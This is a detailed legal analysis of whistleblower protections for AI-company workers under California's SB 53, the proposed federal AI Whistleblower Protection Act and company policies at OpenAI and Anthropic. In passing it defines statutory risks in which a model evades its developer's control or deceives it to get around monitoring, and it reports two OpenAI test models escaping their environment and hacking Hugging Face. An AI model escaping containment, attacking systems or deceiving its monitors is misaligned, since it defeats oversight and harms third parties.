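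The main exception to Section 1102.5 is for an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". Read literally, this would let a company fire an employee for giving a prosecutor a trade secret that proved a crime. The federal trade-secret immunity would protect her from a lawsuit over the disclosure but would not restore her job.

### Risks that break no law

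SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. According to the text on FindLaw, the section protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to identify a law that the developer has broken.

The definition of catastrophic risk is in section 1107, also on FindLaw. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

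- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage to property.

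*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), identifies several gaps in this definition. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the risk falls outside the definition however many people could die, because a human is in charge. A model that could cause hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may also fall outside it. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, whereas New York protects reports of significant danger to even one person. LawAI fears that employees who cannot calculate whether a risk is large enough will keep quiet.

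The exact number of deaths may matter less than LawAI suggests. The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, and someone who fears that a model could help spread a pathogen has little reason to expect fewer than 50 victims. Section 1107 also does not require the disaster to be more likely than not. A Californian court could well consider a 2% chance of catastrophe "material", even though the same chance might fail the "likely" test in British law.

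The word "specific" may also exclude warnings based only on a researcher's general belief that advanced AI is dangerous. She would have a much better case if a test showed that a particular model could guide a novice through making a toxin.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Politico reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). An employee who wanted to report the hack before OpenAI disclosed it could have argued that it revealed a catastrophic risk, because the models had evaded control and carried out a cyberattack. But she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that such behaviour could cause harm on the scale the law requires. OpenAI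 has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation.

### Who counts as a covered employee

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of a model's weights that causes death, injury or loss of property. It is also an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

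LawAI thinks the term "covered employee" probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but it accepts that a court could limit the term to the team that handles catastrophic risks. A broad reading would include information security staff, because they work to prevent the theft of weights. The wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives this reading some support. The bill defines critical safety incidents once for company reporting and again for covered employees. The reporting definition counts a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, while the employee definition also counts one that results in property damage.

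SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the bill's amendments. LawAI objects that frontier developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). These contractors may see a danger before any employee does. Outside evaluation companies are also unprotected, so a developer could end its contract with an evaluator that reported a catastrophic risk to the state.

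Some contractors may still have a claim. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is legally an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) warns companies that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two firms as joint employers. Section 1102.5 also applies to companies that obtain workers through a labour contractor, such as a staffing agency, so an agency worker who reports a violation may have a claim against the AI company as well as the agency.

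*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) harshly criticizes SB 53 over its late amendments. "Illusion" fairly describes the protections for many contractors, but it is too strong for employees, because even those outside the safety team can report a violation of SB 53 itself.

### When a misleading safety report is illegal

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

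- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
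- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Breaking any of these rules violates a state statute, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency or to the right person at work. Section 1107.1 confirms that employees outside the covered group keep this protection.

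SB 53 largely resolves a puzzle that Bullock and Arnold posed in 2025. In their example, a company releases a model with weak safeguards and misrepresents tests that showed the model could plan devastating cyberattacks. The misrepresentation is now probably illegal if the tests revealed a catastrophic risk. The weak safeguards are illegal only if they violate another law or fall short of the company's own framework. Employees therefore have more to report at a company with a detailed framework than at one with a vague framework.

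Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleging that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. Anyone can check whether the assessments were published, but an employee could tell the authorities whether the company had carried them out and what it found.

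The ban on misleading statements does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A company therefore cannot normally omit a test result without telling readers that something is missing.

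Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties for violations of these duties. The penalties apply only to large developers, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

### The omitted test, recipient by recipient

Suppose the employee in the omitted-test example works for a large frontier developer in California. Her company must summarise the results of the risk assessments that its framework requires. If the omitted test was one of these assessments, leaving out its result was probably a violation. If it was an additional experiment, she has to show that the omission made the report materially misleading about catastrophic risk, and a test showing that the model writes persuasive spam would not be enough.

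Her protection then depends on whom she tells.

| Recipient | Any employee who reports a violation | Covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk but no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected |
| A colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Protected if the colleague is also a covered employee |
| The Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| A federal agency | Protected | Protected |
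| The Office of Emergency Services | Protected | Not listed |
| An independent evaluator such as METR | Not listed | Not listed |
| A journalist | Not listed | Not listed |

She can show her manager the memo and ask why the test is missing. If the report is still a draft, there may be no violation yet, but she can refuse to help write a version that would break the law. If she is a covered employee, she can also report the dangerous capability, whatever the report says about it.

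She can go to the Attorney General first, without telling her company. The memo contains no trade secret, so the exception in section 1102.5 does not apply to it. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so a covered employee may be able to include the relevant part of the model's design too. A colleague from the accounts department who disclosed the design would have much weaker protection from dismissal.

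The Attorney General can use the whistleblower's report to seek a penalty, and can share it with other state agencies, the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Before sharing it, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public cannot obtain the report under California's public records law. LawAI complains that the law does not require the Attorney General to accept anonymous reports or keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, so the whistleblower should still leave the dangerous prompts out of her first report and ask how the office would store them.

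An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may be protected from retaliation, but her report may have less chance of changing anything. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change course. It urges both offices to obtain technical expertise.

Neither section protects her if she takes the memo to METR, an independent evaluator outside both her company and the government. She may have an indirect argument under section 1102.5 if the company fires her because it fears she will go to the authorities next. She would need evidence of that fear, such as an email between managers.

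Neither section protects the employee if she goes to a journalist, even when the company plans to release the model the next day. She would do better to call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 expressly allows covered employees to use.

### The ban on contracts and the anonymous channel

Section 1102.5 forbids employers to adopt rules or policies that prevent protected reports. SB 53 extends this prohibition to frontier developers' contracts, so a developer may not use a non-disclosure agreement to keep a covered employee from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements would now be unlawful to the extent that they had that effect. But SB 53 would not stop a company from asking a departing employee never to criticise it in a newspaper. It also refers to employees, not former employees, so it is less clear how much it helps someone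 who has already left.

Frontier developers have to tell covered employees about these rights. They can post a notice at work and give new and remote staff an equivalent one, or send everyone a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it.

A large developer must also provide a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

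This process is weaker than the one in the Right to Warn letter, under which reports would also have gone to regulators and an independent organisation. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and a company could release a model before its directors see a report about it. LawAI also points out that the law does not define "reasonable". The channel might be run by the company's own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, not the employee. The law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify an employee who makes a report, which may be easy if few people can use the channel.

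An employee who uses the anonymous reporting channel properly may still have no protection from retaliation if her identity becomes known. She needs only good faith to use the channel, but to have a retaliation claim under section 1107.1, she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. For example, a researcher might honestly misread a chart and report that a model can design a new pathogen. She is protected if a competent colleague could have made the same mistake, but the company may be able to punish her for the report if a glance at the chart's labels would have corrected it.

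The legislature could have removed this trap by protecting every good-faith report made through the channel. A mistaken internal report does little damage, because the company can check it before anyone outside hears of it. The stricter standard is easier to justify when an employee goes to the authorities.

### If the company retaliates

Section 1107.1 uses the contributing-factor test, so the company bears the burden of proof once the employee has shown that her report played a part in the penalty. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues, for example to keep her in her job. For this she must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, which is much less than she needs to win the case. The court must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could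 help employees a great deal during the kind of delays that wore down Curtis Rookaird and Trevor Murray.

However, the order cannot stop the company from disciplining her for conduct "unrelated to the claim". The company might say that it fired her for mishandling documents. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave this reason for firing three safety researchers, who allege that it was a pretext. If the documents were the evidence for her report, she has a good argument that her handling of them was related to the claim, but a court would have to decide.

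The timing of a penalty may also help her. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) reports that, according to the bill's author, the state's Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims, largely because it was hard to prove why an employer had acted. Under SB 497, a court or the Commissioner presumes retaliation if an employer penalizes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, but the employer can rebut the presumption. In the committee's example, an employer who catches a worker stealing the day after she exercises her rights can still fire her.

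The legislature put this presumption in section 98.6 of the Labor Code. In the version on FindLaw, that section covers conduct protected by Chapter 5 of another part of the code. Chapter 5 includes section 1102.5, so an employee who reports a violation should benefit from the presumption. Lawyers have described its reach differently. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) treats it as part of section 1102.5, but the text of that section contains no presumption.

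Section 98.6 does not mention Chapter 5.1, the new chapter that contains SB 53's whistleblower sections. A covered employee who reports a danger but no violation therefore needs another argument for the presumption. Section 98.6 also protects employees who exercise "any rights afforded them", and the committee cites a 2004 appeals court decision to support reading this as any right in the Labor Code. Because section 1107.1 is in the Labor Code, the employee has a reasonable but uncertain case.

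The presumption would not help an employee whose company waited until the 91st day to retaliate. PPG fired Wallen Lawson some months after he complained about the mis-tinted paint. An employee in his position can still use the contributing-factor test, but has to prove that the complaint contributed to the firing.

### What retaliation costs the company

LawAI calls the state's penalties for retaliation "meagre". SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million for breaches of its transparency duties, but sets no penalty for retaliation. Section 1102.5 sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. Since 2024, this money has gone to the employee instead of the state, but for most AI researchers it would replace only a few days' or weeks' pay.

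Private damages can be much larger than the penalty. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that an employer that violates section 1102.5 owes damages on top of the penalty. Since 2020, a successful employee has also been able to recover her lawyers' fees. Greenberg Traurig reads section 1107.1 as allowing damages too, though the section expressly mentions only injunctions and fees. An engineer at Anthropic who lost a year's median pay would be out about $557,000, based on figures that Ganz and Koch cite, which is nearly 56 times the maximum penalty. Charles Erhart's case cost BofI $3.9 million, including his lawyers' fees and damages for defamation.

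| Sum | Amount | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty under section 1102.5 for one violation | $10,000 | 0.002% |
| One year's median pay for an Anthropic engineer | $557,000 | 0.11% |
| Erhart's damages and lawyers' fees | $3.9 million | 0.78% |

So a company risks far more than the penalty. But a large AI developer could afford an award like Erhart's, and he waited almost ten years for the litigation to end. A company may worry more about a temporary order that keeps a critic employed than about damages it might pay years later.

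### Companies covered, and the first lawsuit

In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to be frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. The true list was probably longer, and new models will have added to it. Outsiders cannot easily check, because SB 53 does not require companies to publish how much computing power they used. If an employee receives the required notice of her rights, her employer probably considers itself covered. To be protected, she also needs an employment contract under California law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

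From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees. The summaries should give the first indication of how many people use the law, though they will not count reports made only within a company.

No retaliation claim under SB 53 appears to have become public. The closest case is Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, filed in a California court in June 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Kim was one of xAI's first hires in 2024 and rose to a leadership position. He says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his calls for safety measures on the chatbot Grok and fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

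Kim lost his job in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect. His lawyers therefore present his warnings as being about illegal conduct, writing that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. If xAI fired a covered employee today for the same warning about weapons, she could rely on the danger itself rather than on a breach of law. She would still have to tie her warning about discrimination to a breach of law, because discrimination is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

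## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

SB 53 applies only in California, and it protects only some employees of frontier developers when they report a danger that breaks no law. The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend similar protection to people who work for any American company that develops or uses AI. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill, S.1792, on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. The House version is H.R.3460.

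### Security lapses and unaddressed dangers

The bill protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means, even if nothing has been stolen yet. An employee could report that her company keeps a new model's weights on a poorly protected server, or write a memo about weak security like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner shared with OpenAI's board.

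An AI violation is either of the following:

- a violation of federal law that relates to AI, or that someone commits while developing, deploying or using it;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

A company can fail to respond to a danger without breaking any law. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a toxin, and the company releases the model without better safeguards, an employee could report the release even if no statute forbids it.

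Unlike SB 53, the bill also doesn't require the danger to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the law for federal employees has used the words "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. Two whistleblower lawyers criticize SB 53 in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) for leaving out harms such as biased hiring software and damage to children's mental health. The federal bill could cover both, since biased hiring can violate federal civil rights law and a chatbot that harms children may endanger public health.

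The requirement that the company failed to respond appropriately is harder to apply. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a paper for AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement and that the bill does not define an appropriate response. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic measure. They overstate the burden somewhat, because the bill protects a reasonable belief, so the employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate.

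Read literally, the bill might not protect a researcher who tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond. Yet a sensible company would want to receive that first report more than any later one.

### Workers, recipients and secrets

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it would also protect someone at a hospital who reports a dangerous diagnostic system. It also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". A former employee might use this provision if her old company barred her from selling shares because she had gone to a regulator. The provision would not help her if the company barred her only because she refused to sign an exit agreement.

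She could report to:

- her supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or the US Attorney General;
- any member or committee of Congress.

Journalists and independent evaluators such as METR are not on the list.

The bill does not specify which documents an employee may hand over. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that an employee who copied files without permission had acted unlawfully. Federal trade-secret immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, and the bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" without making it illegal. An employee who used a trade secret to explain a legal but dangerous practice to an agency might therefore win her job back and still be sued for disclosing the secret.

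### From a complaint to a jury

An employee would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, which would follow the procedures and contributing-factor test of AIR21, the aviation statute. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not delayed it in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

An employee must complain to the Department of Labor before she can sue. AIR21 allows 90 days for the complaint, and the bill gives no other deadline for it, so an employee who waited a year would probably be too late. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, not the complaint. The lawsuit must also be filed within three years of when the employee knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.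 Gitau and colleagues treat the later of these two dates as the deadline, but the bill bars a lawsuit once either has passed.

A whistleblower who won under the bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her lawyers' fees. The bill offers no reward like the SEC's. The value of double back pay would depend on whether it included equity. An engineer earning Anthropic's reported median of $557,000, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for a year out of work if only her cash pay counted, and about $1.1 million if her equity counted too. Neither sum would help her sell shares she already owned if the company kept her out of its tender offers.

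No contract or company policy could take these rights away, and no company could force her into private arbitration first. But the bill would not stop companies from asking staff to sign agreements that appear to forbid reports. This omission is odd because *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) gives the chilling effect of such agreements as a reason for the bill.

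### The omitted test under federal and Californian law

The federal bill would help the employee in the omitted-test example most if she wanted to report the dangerous capability itself. It would protect anyone at the company who reported it, including an accountant who found the management memo by chance or a contractor who ran the test, as long as they reasonably believed that the company had not responded appropriately. SB 53 would probably not protect the accountant or the contractor for such a report.

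If the company strengthened the model's safeguards in response to the result but left the test out of its report, she would struggle to identify a failure to respond to the danger. In California, the omission itself may violate SB 53, in which case section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code would protect her for reporting it. The federal bill does not cover violations of state law, so she would need to identify a violation of federal law, such as a misleading statement to investors.

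| | California | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Violations an employee can report | State and federal law | Federal law |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks | Substantial and specific dangers that the company has not appropriately addressed |
| Who can report those dangers | Employees responsible for the relevant risks | All employees and contractors |
| Lost pay | Ordinary damages, which SB 53 does not expressly mention | Double back pay |
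| Presumption of retaliation within 90 days | For reports of violations; uncertain for other dangers | None |
| Getting her job back before the case ends | Temporary court order | Probably, if the Labor Department finds reasonable cause, as under AIR21 |

The bill has no clause that overrides state law, so an employee in California could use whichever law suited her case. She should leave any dangerous prompts out of what she sends to a congressional office, because the bill does not require recipients to store reports securely or keep them secret.

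### AIWI's amendments

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with amendments in five groups.

| Subject | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| What people can report | Remove the failure-to-respond requirement; add violations of state AI laws; protect people who assist a whistleblower or refuse an unlawful order |
| Who can report | Add anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement |
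| Penalties | Fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation; make deliberate retaliation a crime |
| Remedies | Count equity in back pay; presume retaliation within 90 days; protect employees' visas; ban agreements that discourage reports; allow temporary court orders |
| Reporting channels | Protect disclosure to the public in some circumstances |

Adding state law would most help the employee in the omitted-test example, because the bill would then cover a report that violates SB 53. The proposal on access would help a researcher at METR who discovers that a developer has misreported her test results. The bill might protect her from METR, her employer, but not from the developer. Sayidali and colleagues also want to protect unpaid testers, whose access a developer can revoke. They accept that a developer may fairly cut off someone who breaks its terms of service, so a court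 would have to decide whether that was the real reason for revoking access.

The equity proposal addresses uncertainty about whether stock options count as wages. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that they do not. A sentence in the bill would settle the question before an employee had to risk her savings on it.

The proposed ban on agreements that discourage reporting copies the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Sayidali and colleagues note that one case under that rule led to an $18 million penalty in fiscal year 2024, and that companies still write such agreements.

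The penalties are more contentious. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million for one act of retaliation, compared with at most $10,000 under section 1102.5. Individuals who retaliated knowingly and wilfully could go to prison for up to one year, or five if the employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Many AI safety reports would concern such a danger, so a manager who demoted a researcher out of spite could face the longer sentence. Such a penalty seems severe, and it would give companies a strong reason to oppose the bill.

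Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who disclosed information publicly if her earlier report, internal or external, had achieved nothing within a reasonable time. They would also protect her if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting elsewhere would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Their proposal goes further than the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, under which an unanswered internal report is not enough to justify going public. The proposal excludes classified information but not dangerous technical details, which need an exclusion at least as much. Ganz and Koch are among the four people who propose this protection, though they held back from recommending it in their guide.

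### Possible objections to the bill

No company or legislator appears to have published a detailed case against the bill, but its wording is open to some objections. A company cannot know in advance what a court will consider an "appropriate" response, so the word is a problem for employers as well as employees. The bill's definition of AI also includes any set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task, which could cover ordinary software.

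Objections about secrecy are weaker because the bill does not protect publication. A company might still worry about employees sharing trade secrets with any of the 535 members of Congress. The bill also has no special procedure for classified information, though its requirement of a "lawful act" should exclude illegal disclosures. Congress could address both concerns by specifying where employees should send sensitive material and requiring recipients to protect it.

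### Grassley's attempts to pass it

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which had taken no action on it by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley chairs a different committee, so he could not schedule a vote there. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the labour committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. In June, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

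In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Legal 500 reported in November that the bill was still pending. It is not publicly clear who objected or why. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an AI bill that week, but *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) identifies it as Senator Mark Warner's separate bill on AI risk management. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking a range of other requests before the recess, so an objection to Grassley's bill may not have been about whistleblowers.

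This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill, which was probably the last realistic chance to pass Grassley's proposal in this Congress.

Its prospects may then improve. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Bernie Sanders is expected to chair the labour committee and that Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. But the bill will have to compete with much broader AI legislation for time and attention.

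### Would federal law displace the state protections?

Some of that legislation would override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a co-sponsor of the whistleblower bill, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Part of it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and Congress could renew the ban. The ban would not affect general consumer protection and civil rights laws. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expects federal law to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

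Section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it applies to every industry and doesn't regulate how companies build models. It also covers violations of federal law, so it could protect someone who reported a breach of the new federal duties. Section 1107.1, SB 53's rule on dangers that involve no violation of law, is more vulnerable. California could argue that it regulates how companies treat employees rather than how they build models. But Section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers and came from a frontier safety law, so a court might hold that Congress had displaced it along with the rest of that law.

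Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as an exception because its general whistleblower law also protects reports of danger, while most other states protect only reports of legal violations. This protection looks safer than Illinois's because it does not depend on the RAISE Act, New York's new law on frontier AI. Illinois's ban on retaliation, which may cover disclosures to the press, is part of the state's frontier AI law, SB 315. If SB 315 no longer applied, the ban could be lost too, and Grassley's bill would not replace it.

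The Great American AI Act draft included its own whistleblower protections. If Congress displaced the state laws without passing those protections or Grassley's bill, an employee in California could lose her right to report a catastrophic risk that involved no illegal conduct. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and Grassley's bill, she could be better off than she is now, because a breach of the new federal safety duties would count as an AI violation under his bill.

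Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November so that it would displace only less strict state laws. Section 1107.1 might then survive, depending on how a court compared it with any federal protection. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) explains that President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in December 2025. That order does not itself repeal any state law, so employees can rely on the state protections until Congress or a court displaces them.

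## Company whistleblowing policies, and whether their promises bind

Some people who report AI dangers have little protection apart from their company's own promise not to retaliate. They include the contractors whom SB 53 does not cover, and the group will grow if Congress preempts that law. OpenAI published a policy with a non-retaliation promise in October 2024, and Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. An employee would probably struggle to enforce either promise in court.

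### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long and set no deadlines. In January 2026 the company replaced it with the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can raise concerns with a manager, the Compliance team or an anonymous Integrity Line, among other channels.

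OpenAI separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, or endangering people at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. A concern can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule and the potential harm is smaller than SB 53 requires.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and reports of safety concerns very differently. For misconduct, it aims to reply within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may then take the matter to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation,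 and promises only to tell the reporter when it is over. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the new deadlines without mentioning that they appear only in the section on misconduct.

The employee in the omitted-test example should therefore word her report carefully. OpenAI counts any violation of AI safety law as misconduct, but counts violations of its own AI safety policies only if they are intentional. It lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework for managing severe risks as a safety concern. If she reports only that a worrying test is missing, she may get a discussion with no end date, but adding that the omission may violate SB 53 gives her a good argument for an investigation and an update within 30 days.

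OpenAI's whistleblowing policy forbids any adverse action against someone for using it, from dismissal to deliberate isolation. The reporter must reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. But the policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, and a manager who wants to punish a critic can do a lot of harm in a performance review.

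Staff may also report to government agencies and legislatures without telling the company, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. In 2024 it had said only that it did not prohibit such reports. The list of outside authorities does not include journalists or independent evaluators. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and it does the same for taking documents outside its IT system "unless protected by law". An employee could therefore break the policy by collecting evidence for a report that the policy encourages. Charles Erhart's case shows how long it can take to find out whether the law protects an employee who copies documents.

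OpenAI's 2026 policy is weaker than its 2024 policy in at least one respect. The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The main text of the 2026 policy contains no such ban, although the company says it can't access the Integrity Line's metadata.

In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI appears to misstate the law. It tells staff that the law may protect public disclosure if they reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and nobody took appropriate action in time. Under the Whistleblowing Directive, an unanswered internal report alone is not enough. An employee who relied on this wording could go to the press too early and lose her protection.

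### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover illegal conduct and other wrongdoing. A researcher who thinks the RSP itself is too weak has no breach to report under the published policy.

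| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025), as AIWI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | Employees and board members; apparently research partners and evaluators too |
| About what | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| To whom | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line, among others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if the reporter wishes |
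| Who investigates | An assigned team for misconduct; Compliance reviews safety concerns with experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer, receives the report |
| Deadlines | 2 business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | AIWI mentions none |
| Retaliation | Forbidden if the reporter has a reasonable belief | Anthropic considers internal reports about the RSP legally protected |
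| Outside disclosure | Government agencies and legislatures | AIWI mentions no provision |

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when Anthropic published the policy, is responsible for the company's compliance with the RSP. An employee who reports a breach may therefore be telling him he has failed at his job, even if she doesn't accuse him personally. The president, who receives reports about him, is also part of management.

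AIWI could not tell why Anthropic considers these reports legally protected. SB 53 may now provide a legal basis in some cases. If the company's published safety framework contains the same commitment as the RSP, breaking it may violate state law, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported the breach to her manager. The section would not protect a report about a purely voluntary commitment.

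Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in one way, by committing to monitor its policy and have people inside and outside the company review it. It has not committed to publishing the results.

### The campaign for publication

AIWI began its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Stuart Russell. It argues that outsiders can't find gaps in a policy they can't read, and that the policies contain no trade secrets. Companies in other industries, such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML, already publish theirs. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

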